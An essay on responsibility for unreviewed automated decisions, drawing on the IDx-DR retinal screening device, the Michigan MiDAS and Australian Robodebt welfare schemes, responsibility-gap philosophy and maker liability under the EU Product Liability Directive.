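# Who is responsible for automated decisions that no person reviews: the role of data and validation choices

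## Decisions no person reviews, and the choices fixed before they are made

An autonomous decision system produces output that takes effect without a person reviewing the individual case. Medicine has had such a system since April 2018, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes can do to the retina. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both of the patient's eyes, and the software returns one of two results. According to the American College of Physicians' *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), one result refers the patient to an eye care professional, and the other reads "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". No clinician looks at the photographs. According to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*,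 a doctor may pass the result on, but only an abnormal result sends the patient to someone who will examine the eye.

If the negative result is wrong, the patient goes home with a treatable disease that nothing else in the visit will reveal. In its decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the FDA treats false negatives as the main risk of the device and relies on later events to catch them. The disease progresses slowly, so a repeat screening may find it, and some patients will see an eye specialist that year anyway. The second safeguard is weaker than it looks, because many patients miss their eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule. That is a large part of the reason for screening them in primary care, so the patients who most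 need the device are probably also among the least likely to have its result checked.

When nobody reviews the case, only something done earlier or later can stop an error. Upstream controls, such as data requirements and validation studies, apply before anyone uses the system on real cases, while downstream controls, such as case review, audit, monitoring and appeal, apply during or after use. One proposal is that if no person decides the case, responsibility should rest on the choices people made before the system went into use.

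### Where a person can stand

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a safeguard against machine error, is vague enough to make almost any system sound safe. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) draw a sharper distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if no output can take effect without a human contribution, and a "switch" if the output takes effect by default but a person could stop or change it. A system that acts only once an operator approves may look nearly the same as one that gives the operator a minute to object, but if the operator falls asleep, the first does nothing and the second goes ahead.

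In the remaining arrangement, nobody approves the output or can stop it before it takes effect. IDx-DR's reading of a retinal photograph is an example.

A gate guarantees that someone is present, but not that they scrutinize the decision. Baum and Laux point out that a person who clicks "approve" on every case is a necessary part of the process but provides no real oversight. Reviewers also show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong.

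A system labeled "autonomous" may need a person's approval before it acts, or it may act unless a person stops it. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a taxonomy for medical billing codes that an editorial panel revised in May 2026, has three autonomous levels, all of which involve a doctor. At Level I, a doctor must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the doctor has a reasonable opportunity to cancel the action, and at Level III, treatment continues unless a doctor steps in.

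In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. A monitoring layer tracks cancer detection and recall rates at each site and returns the site to full human reading if the rates leave set limits. Vara presents this as the continuous oversight that European law requires, with a human "on the loop". That description is fair for the site as a whole but not for a woman whose cancer the software has reported as normal, because periodic review can change only later decisions.

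### Choices that every later case inherits

A mistaken choice fixed before a system is used recurs in every case it affects, whereas a tired human reader's slip harms one patient. The maker of IDx-DR, now Digital Diagnostics, accepts that bias can enter at every stage, and the commentary *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* lists these as the choice of disease and severity, the design of the algorithm, the training data, the validation and the place of use.

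Intended use comes first, because it determines what the other choices are for. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, on one model of camera, and the labelling includes a warning that the software does not screen for glaucoma. Software limited in this way can miss other eye diseases. In the trial that supported the authorisation, it did not flag six people with enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had some form of the disease. A patient told that the result is "negative" may well conclude that their eyes are healthy.

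Someone must then decide what the system should predict, which is called its target label. For IDx-DR, the target is retinopathy at level 35 or above on a standard severity scale, or macular edema (swelling of the central retina), in at least one eye, so a patient with mild retinopathy correctly receives a negative result. A more serious problem arises when the label stands in for something that nobody measured. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes a finding by Obermeyer and colleagues about software that used future healthcare cost as a measure of how ill patients were. Health systems had historically spent less on Black patients than on similarly ill patients of other races, so the software underestimated Black patients' need. It would still have passed a conventional test of predictive validity, because it was predicting cost, which is easy to measure.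 The guidance in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends recording who chose each label and how they produced it, with a warning wherever the label is a proxy.

The data sample determines which kinds of patients the system learns from. *Toward equitable digital health* gives the example of an algorithm that is trained mainly on data from large urban hospitals and performs poorly on rural or primary care patients, whose illnesses present differently.

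A reference standard is the answer that counts as correct when developers train or test the system. According to *Bias in medical AI*, that answer in clinical records is often one practitioner's subjective decision. A system that reproduces the practitioner's mistake is then graded as correct. The standard for IDx-DR was stricter. Three expert readers voted on wide-field photographs, and readers also examined a cross-sectional scan of the retina for swelling. Of 19 people in whom the scan showed swelling at the centre of the retina, the photographs alone had revealed it in only 6.

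The next choice is the threshold, the level of evidence at which the system answers "yes". It affects both sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. For a given system, a lower threshold raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* found that EyeArt, another retinal system, tended to overestimate severity, and attributed this to a design that prioritises avoiding missed cases. That preference is defensible in screening, but it is still a judgement about how many needless referrals are acceptable to avoid one missed case, and somebody makes it once on behalf of everyone. The threshold need not stay fixed, however. Vara sets an operating point for each site and monitors it. Baum and Laux would count a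 setting that people can inspect and revise during use as a form of human control, whereas a choice that nobody can revisit is only part of the design.

An automated device should give no answer in some cases. IDx-DR allows three attempts at usable photographs and three more after drops have widened the pupils. If those fail, it returns no result. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, done for the maker, of AEYE-DS, a newer device that follows the same rule. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people without a result had the disease (the FDA's summary counts 38 such people). A clinic that treated a missing result as good news would send them home, so the labelling directs people without a result to an eye specialist. With a laxer rule about image quality, the device might have given some of the 10 a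 "negative" result.

The last choice is how to test the whole system. Clinical validation is evidence from patients that the system performs its medical task. It can be retrospective, using stored data, or prospective, using new patients. A test that overstates performance leads people to trust the system too much. A nearly identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, while IDx-DR reached 87% in primary care. Prospective evidence is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. The others may have passed other kinds of tests, but a buyer cannot assume they were tested on new patients under a protocol fixed in advance.

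### What "responsible" can mean

If one of these choices leads to a missed diagnosis and the patient loses sight, responsibility can be causal, moral or legal. Anyone whose act or omission made a difference is causally responsible, including the engineer who set the threshold, the clinic that bought the device, and perhaps the patient who skipped the next screening. Moral responsibility is narrower and belongs to people who could have foreseen and avoided the harm, and whom it is therefore fair to hold to account. Legal responsibility depends on what statutes, contracts and courts assign to a role, and a company can bear it without having done anything wrong.

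Blame is different from the duty to explain and the duty to compensate. A maker that tested its product carefully and chose a reasonable threshold may not deserve blame for a patient the product missed, but may still have to compensate that patient. The clinic may owe the patient no money but still owe an explanation of what happened, because it is the only party the patient has met.

Some definitions combine the question of who reviews a decision with the question of who is liable for it. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous medical AI as systems that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. But a hospital could use a system whose decisions nobody reviews under a contract that leaves the hospital liable, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the maker's acceptance of liability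 for IDx-DR "innovative but exceptional". Who pays for an error is decided separately from who reviews the case, and a promise to pay does not show who was at fault.

A patient cannot sue software, but *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) lists four other possible defendants: the manufacturer, the developer, the institution that uses the system and whoever maintains it. It is disputed whether they cover every case or leave a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person or body can fairly be made to answer.

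### What it takes to replace a reviewer

An invented example shows how much the choices made before a system is used would have to achieve. A clinic network screens 10,000 people, 1,000 (10%) of whom have the disease, using a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The system flags 900 of the people with the disease and misses 100. It clears 8,100 of the 9,000 healthy people and wrongly flags 900.

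Now add a reviewer who looks at the negative results and catches 40% of the misses. That leaves 60. If the network removes the reviewer and wants to do no worse, the system itself may miss only 60 of the 1,000, so its sensitivity must rise from 90% to 94%. The general rule is

new miss rate = old miss rate × (1 − reviewer's catch rate),

where the miss rate is 1 minus sensitivity. Here 10% × 0.6 gives 6%. How common the disease is drops out of the calculation. What matters is how good the reviewer was: with a catch rate of 10% the system needs only 91% sensitivity, and with 80% it needs 98%.

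The rule assumes that the reviewer introduces no errors. If the reviewer also looks at the flagged cases and wrongly clears 2% of the 900 people who are ill, 18 more patients go untreated. The total is then 78, which a system without review would match at a sensitivity of 92.2%. If the reviewer wrongly clears about 4.4%, review no longer reduces the number of missed cases. An argument for keeping or removing human review therefore needs figures for how many errors reviewers correct and how many they introduce.

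The maker also cannot simply lower the threshold until sensitivity reaches 94%. If specificity fell to 85% as a result, false alarms would rise from 900 to 1,350. To gain the four points without more false alarms, the maker has to make the system better at telling sick people from healthy ones. Demonstrating that improvement also takes a lot of work. To measure a sensitivity near 94% to within two percentage points either way, at 95% confidence, a study needs about 540 people with the disease, which means screening about 5,400 people at this prevalence.

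The rule also does not account for which patients are missed. Sixty misses give the same sensitivity whether they are scattered at random or concentrated in one clinic or one ethnic group, but a mistaken choice of data or label tends to concentrate them. The remaining questions are whether upstream controls can deliver a gain of this size and who is accountable to the patients if they cannot.

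## Whether removing human review leaves harms nobody answers for

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), published more than a decade before IDx-DR, Andreas Matthias makes the best-known argument that automation can leave harms for which no one is responsible. He starts from the premise that people can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. This condition is usually easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it knows what to expect and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the defect. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

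Machines that learn disrupt this division. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, which nobody can read as a list of rules, so its maker can only give it examples and observe its outputs. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error after delivery, which unavoidably involves mistakes. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

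The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if that person could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can foresee or control some of the things a learning machine does.
3. Some of those things cause harm.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some harms.

Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so he concludes that society faces a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

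Much depends on whether a person has to foresee the particular error, such as one patient's missed disease, or only that the system will make errors of that kind. With almost any complicated system, nobody could have foreseen the particular error, but it is doubtful that responsibility requires this, because people often answer for risks whose victims they could not have named. It is more plausible that responsibility requires foreseeing the kind of error, and often someone could have foreseen that.

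Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its developers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias says that the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm, having done the best that anyone could. But the programmer foresaw the false alarms and chose them over missed cancers. If the programmer is blameless, it is because the choice was reasonable, and a person can explain and defend a reasonable choice. Matthias also considers having an expert check every diagnosis, but replies that the system is meant for places without a senior pathologist. The same is largely true of retinal screening in primary care.

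### Four kinds of responsibility

Matthias mostly treats responsibility as a single thing that is either present or missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide it into four kinds and argue that each can be missing for its own reasons, including in systems that do not learn.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the example of an avoidable crash involving an automated car to show how culpability, or blame for wrongdoing, can be hard to assign. No individual could have predicted or prevented the crash. The driver, the carmaker, its software suppliers and the agencies that set standards and license drivers all had some part in it, but each may have a legitimate excuse. Large bureaucracies produced the same "problem of many hands" long before machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can expect to escape blame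 will take less care, that victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and that the public will look for a scapegoat.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to others. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody accuses her of wrongdoing.

Public accountability is the duty of public officials to explain their actions to a forum such as a parliament. When a government department bases its decisions on privately built software, discretion passes to analysts and contractors whose work is harder for the public to examine.

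Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. It fails when engineers or managers consider only a system's technical benefits and do not see preventing harm as their job.

### The case that there is no gap

Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, and that when one does not apply, people can usually still make demands of another kind. Other sceptics of the gap stress the decision to deploy. The maker of a screening device whose trial found 87% sensitivity, as the IDx-DR trial did, knows that the device will miss about 13 of every 100 people with the disease, even though it cannot foresee which ones. An airline that overbooks its flights likewise cannot say in January which passenger it will turn away in June, yet nobody thinks this excuses it from answering to that passenger.

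On this view, the people deploying a system know that it is unpredictable. If they cannot say how often it will fail, they can wait, test it further or limit its use. If they go ahead anyway, they have accepted a risk of unknown size. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without properly advertising their dangers.

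Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call such views "deflationism". They argue that deflationists underestimate how much AI changes the attribution of blame, and overlook failures of explanation and of active responsibility. The first objection has some force. A person who knows an error rate is answerable for accepting it, but is blameworthy only if accepting it was unreasonable. So when a carefully tested device misses a patient, there may be nobody to blame.

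However, a harm that nobody wrongly caused does not seem to leave a responsibility gap, because there is no wrongdoer to hold responsible. Matthias accepts this for a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, where the technician is not at fault and society bears the loss. The duties to explain the harm and to compensate for it remain, and someone can perform both.

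Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody had measured the error, such as a much higher miss rate in one group of patients. Not knowing about the error excuses the designers only if they had no reason to look for it. That depends on what was known at the time and what a test would have cost, and investigators can usually find out both.

### What responsibility for design-time choices covers

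The proposal to base responsibility on design-time choices combines Matthias's view that nobody controls the individual output, which makes it unfair to blame whoever was most closely involved, with the sceptics' view that choosing the risk is enough to make a person answerable. The proposal works better for some of the four kinds of responsibility than for others.

Making particular people answerable for data and validation choices works best for active responsibility, because they then know, before any harm occurs, that they have a duty to get the label or threshold right. But they may still lack the time, money or motive to fulfil it.

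Examining earlier data and validation choices shows that someone is culpable only if a choice was careless. The problem of many hands also remains, since one team may pick the data, another may set the threshold, and a committee may approve the validation study. Looking at these earlier choices helps with that problem only if someone recorded who decided what, and on what evidence.

Moral accountability is only partly preserved. A designer can explain why the threshold was set where it is, which explains why the device misses some people but is a poor explanation of why it missed a particular patient. The clinician who sees that patient may not be able to give even the general explanation.

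On its own, the proposal is weakest on public accountability. Design-time choices happen out of sight, often inside a company, and those affected may not know that anyone made them. Unless someone publishes the choices and an outside body can demand reasons for them, the people formally responsible never have to answer for them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn of "legal solutionism", the belief that a new liability rule can solve all these problems. A rule that makes the maker pay may compensate the patient but leave the other duties unperformed.

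### MiDAS

A case from public benefits shows what happens when those other duties fail. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The claimants' account of it appears in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), an early federal appeals court ruling that took their allegations as true. Employers reported wages quarterly, and claimants reported theirs weekly. MiDAS spread the quarterly figure evenly across the weeks and treated a mismatch with the claimant's reports as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and entered a finding of fraud if they didn't reply within ten days.

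Two rules were faulty. The first used averaging, which created mismatches in the records of people who had reported correctly. The second treated an unanswered message as proof of intent. Fraud requires intent, and neither a wage record nor a failure to reply shows it. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment.

Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that August, after about 22 months. It later reviewed 40,195 findings that the system had made alone and reversed about 85%, or roughly 34,000. It also reversed about 44% of another 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between these rates is not an exact measure of the effect of human review. Still, the high reversal rate in the second group suggests that staff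 who started from an automated accusation often failed to correct it.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after the automated findings stopped.

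### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Between about July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt. According to Justice Beach in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the system took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights of a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. Anyone with a discrepancy had to explain it. If they did not provide enough information, the department decided that they owed a debt, which it could recover from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

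In an invented example, someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$13,000 in total, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system spreads the A$13,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, and so calculates A$6,500 of undeclared income for the months when the person earned nothing. The tax record and the person's reports are both accurate. Better data of the same kind would not have prevented the error, because the tax records did not show when in the period the person earned the money, and the law tied benefits to income in each fortnight.

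Under the robodebt scheme, the Commonwealth unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against approximately 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. Staff had previously handled about that many cases in a year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the royal commission into the scheme identified the removal of human review as a key factor in the harm.

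Officials were warned repeatedly that the scheme might be unlawful. According to the royal commission's account, quoted by Beach, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change. Once the scheme was running, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaged debts, but each appeal could cancel only one person's debt, and the department kept using averaging.

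Litigation finally stopped the scheme. In November 2019 the Commonwealth conceded in a test case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people pursued, that her debt was invalid, and a class action began the same month. The class action led to a first settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It said the flaw "should have been obvious" to senior officials and ministers, because many people on benefits do not earn a steady income, but it saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful.

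The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. To prove this, a claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and also that the official knew of or recklessly disregarded the likely harm. The Commonwealth settled again. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a payment of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs.

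The Commonwealth admitted no liability, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). Beach nevertheless thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to establish the Commonwealth's responsibility, however difficult it would have been to prove the case against individual officials. The total cost to the government exceeds A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Claimants who paid money towards an unlawful debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 or an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026) gives mid-2028 as the expected start of individually assessed payments, 13 years after the scheme began.

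Finding individuals at fault took longer and produced less. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. A report on that decision by the Inspector of the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2024) focused on what the head of the commission did after declaring a conflict of interest over one of the six. An investigation began in April 2025 and found in March 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017.

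Neither faces prosecution on that basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was too little admissible evidence, partly because criminal courts could not hear key admissions made during the investigation. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. The royal commission had been harsher, finding that he "chose not to inquire" why the legal advice had apparently reversed. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

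### A failure of principle or of institutions

Matthias's argument does not explain either case, because neither averaging rule involved learning, and anyone could have worked out by hand, in advance, whom it would wrongly accuse. Officials could foresee the kind of error and had the power to stop it. In Australia, the lawyers had put their doubts in writing. The people harmed went without an answer for years because institutions did not act on what some of their members knew.

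The involvement of many people made it easier to avoid blame. Morrison escaped a corruption finding partly because others had given misleading advice, and the two findings of corruption were for deceiving colleagues and an investigator, not for the decision to average incomes. A defender of Matthias could call this a gap in culpability for the rule itself. I think that description is too generous to the people involved, because the royal commission and the courts were able to identify in some detail who should have asked what, and when. They needed thousands of internal documents to do so, which is a failure of record-keeping and disclosure.

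These cases show that a responsibility gap can last for years even when the system does not change after release, so making machines more predictable would not necessarily prevent one. They do not refute Matthias on systems that learn after release, where the version that harms someone may differ from the version anyone tested. But an institution that ignores tribunal rulings about simple division is also unlikely to notice a subtle error in a neural network.

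The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would give outsiders a way to question choices made when a system is designed. It recommended that departments that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that a public body have the power to audit these systems, that budget proposals state whether they need a change in the law, that social security rulings on important legal points be published, and that agency heads remain open to investigation after they leave.

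Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the more powerful structural sources of the risk. The origins of Robodebt support his view. The government expected the package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years, the minister had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop", and the royal commission described how pressure for savings passed down through management. Publishing the averaging rule would have made the error easier to find, but the officials who already knew about the error would still have been under pressure to deliver the savings.

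## The case for holding the maker responsible

Robodebt's averaging rule survived for years partly because the people who kept it in place did not bear the consequences of its errors. The case for holding makers responsible rests on a similar point about incentives. The company that builds a screening device chooses the training data, sets the threshold and decides how many patients to test it on. Before any clinic uses the device, those choices have largely determined how often it will be wrong. A company that has to pay for the errors has a reason to weigh the cost of better data or a longer trial against the harm they would prevent. If the clinic or the patient pays instead, the company saves money by testing less, and they can do little about the error rate except stop using the device.

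Abramoff and colleagues, who make the creator's liability part of their definition of autonomous medical AI, also supply a reason for not blaming the clinic. They point out that before the first such device, only ophthalmologists and optometrists, about 0.02% of Americans, did the work it does. The staff of a primary care clinic cannot check the device's reading, and if they could, they would need the device less. Most hospital imaging software instead moves urgent scans up a radiologist's worklist or highlights part of an image, according to *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026). The physician, who can look at the same image and disagree with the software, issues the report and remains responsible for it.

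Abramoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, so the proposal comes partly from someone whose company would have to pay. That counts in its favour, but the promise also helps sales, because a clinic is more likely to buy a device if it does not expect patients to sue the clinic over the readings.

### What the promise covers

A maker can reasonably promise to take responsibility only for the labelled use, because it has tested no other. For IDx-DR, this promise would cover a false negative for a patient within the intended use. It would not cover a clinic that used a different camera, screened a patient who already had the diagnosis, or sent someone home because the device returned no result. Nor would it cover missed glaucoma or a referral that the clinic forgot to pass on. These exclusions are mostly fair to the maker, but the patient did not choose the camera and has probably never seen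 the label.

A maker can also accept liability without agreeing to pay for every error. Doctors are liable for malpractice when their care falls below their profession's standard, and the same condition presumably applies to a maker that takes over a doctor's liability. IDx-DR misses roughly 13 in 100 people with the disease. The maker might accept full responsibility for these readings but owe the patients nothing, because the device performed as advertised.

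A patient may also be unable to enforce a voluntary promise that appears only in the maker's contract with the clinic. Even if the patient can enforce it, the promise is worth no more than the maker's assets and insurance. To give patients firmer protection, the law has to settle when an error counts as a defect.

### How a design-defect claim works

A person who sues over a product generally has to prove that it was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A single bottle that cracks because of a flaw in its glass has a manufacturing defect, but if every bottle cracks because the glass is too thin, the defect is in the design. Copies of a program are identical, so when one gives a wrong diagnosis, the question is nearly always whether the program's design or the warnings that came with it were defective.

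American courts often ask the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced the risk without unacceptable drawbacks. For a screening device, this might be a lower threshold, a target label closer to the disease itself, or training data with more patients like the claimant. Each of these changes has drawbacks. In the invented clinic network that screened 10,000 people, lowering the threshold found 40 more people with the disease but led to 450 more needless referrals, about 11 for each extra case found. A court could reasonably decide either way whether the original threshold was defective.

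The claimant must then show that the alternative would have helped. This is easier with software than with most products, because an expert can rerun the stored photographs at the lower threshold and see whether the result changes. She must also show what harm earlier treatment would have prevented, since the device did not cause her disease.

Iong accepts that inadequate data can make an algorithm defective, but sees a difficulty with systems that keep learning after sale. Their developers can argue that the fault comes from what the system learned later, from data they did not choose.

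### When a maker owes patients a larger study

A negligence claim concerns the maker's conduct rather than the product. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test that lawyers still use. Under this test, a person must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

The calculation needs an extra step for a validation study, because a study prevents harm only if there is a fault, the study finds it, and the maker then fixes the device or narrows its use.

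Suppose a maker expects its device to screen 200,000 people, 20,000 of whom have the disease. One group makes up a tenth of the patients, including 2,000 with the disease, but the maker's trial included hardly anyone from this group. The maker thinks there is a one in five chance that the device's sensitivity in this group is 77%, rather than the 87% found overall. The lower figure would mean 200 more missed cases. If one in 20 of those people loses their sight as a result, 10 people will be harmed, and a court might value each loss at $300,000.

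To look for the fault, the maker would have to screen about 1,000 more people from the group, about 100 of whom would have the disease. A study of that size would detect a 10-point shortfall about four times in five. At $350 a person, it would cost $350,000.

expected harm avoided = chance of a fault × chance of finding it × people harmed × loss per person

= 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 × $300,000 = $480,000

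The study costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, so a maker that skips it is negligent. But if the device will screen only 100,000 people, the expected benefit falls to $240,000 and the maker can skip the study without being negligent. The benefit also falls if the group is smaller. If it made up 2% of patients instead of 10%, the benefit at the original sales figure would be $96,000, while finding 100 people with the disease would cost at least as much as before. The test therefore tends to excuse makers for not studying small groups, whose members are already the most likely to be missing from the data.

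A maker that had to pay for the harm regardless of fault would do the same calculation and might skip the same studies, but it would then have to compensate the patients it had decided not to protect. Those patients would also not have to argue about the one-in-five figure, a guess that nobody can check afterwards and that the maker has every reason to understate.

### Proof under the EU's Product Liability Directive

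The main objection to relying on makers' liability is that an injured patient could never prove that the maker's data or validation choices were at fault. The trial protocol, the make-up of the training data and the results for each group of patients are in the company's files. In the Robodebt litigation, the documents that supported the later claims came out only because of a royal commission.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, largely meets this objection. It replaces a law from 1985 and makes liability strict, so a maker whose defective product causes damage must pay even if it took every care. Its definition of a product expressly includes software, which settles what *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes as an old dispute. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone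 software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. A hospital that substantially modifies a system outside the maker's control, perhaps by retraining it, can itself become liable as a manufacturer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person has a right to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the labelling, the reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, and the effect of any ability to keep learning. They must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. That factor helps someone whose diagnosis was missed, but it is one of several, and a court may still find that a device with an honestly stated miss rate was as safe as anyone could expect.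 An older product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

Suppose sensitivity in the neglected group really was 77%, and a woman from that group lost her sight after a negative result. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must require the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for the trial results broken down by patient group. The court can protect trade secrets and order the maker to present the material in a form she can understand.

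The court presumes that the device was defective if the maker does not disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage or that the device breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. She is unlikely to show an obvious malfunction, because a wrong "negative" looks the same as a right one. She is more likely to show a breach. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires makers of high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative data for training and testing. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that an amending package has weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it.

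She needs the most help with causation. Of every 100 people in her group who have the disease, the device misses 23, but it would have missed 13 of them even if it had worked as well for her group as for everyone else. The chance that the defect explains her missed diagnosis is therefore 10 in 23, or about 43%. If a court required her to show that the defect more probably than not caused her loss, she would lose on those figures, as would every other patient in the group. Under the Directive, once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Untreated disease is the kind of damage one would expect from a device that misses too many cases.

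Another presumption helps a claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" in proving her case because the technology is complex. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if she cannot prove them but shows that they are at least likely. A 43% chance may not be enough, so the presumption based on typical damage matters more to her.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Software makes this unusually direct, because the maker can run the woman's photographs through a corrected version of the device. If that version also misses the disease, the defect probably made no difference in her case.

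### The maker's defences

A maker can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The European Parliament and Council removed this defence where the defect comes from software or updates within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker that can still send updates counts as having control. This answers much of Iong's worry about systems that keep learning, because a maker that can still update its device can hardly deny responsibility for how the device changes after sale.

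The defence that bears most on data and validation concerns risks that nobody could have discovered. The maker must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to find the defect, not just that the maker did not know about it. Anyone could have found the 10-point shortfall by testing enough people from the group, so the defence should fail in the woman's case. It should fail even if the device had been expected to screen only 100,000 people and the negligence test had excused the maker from running the study.

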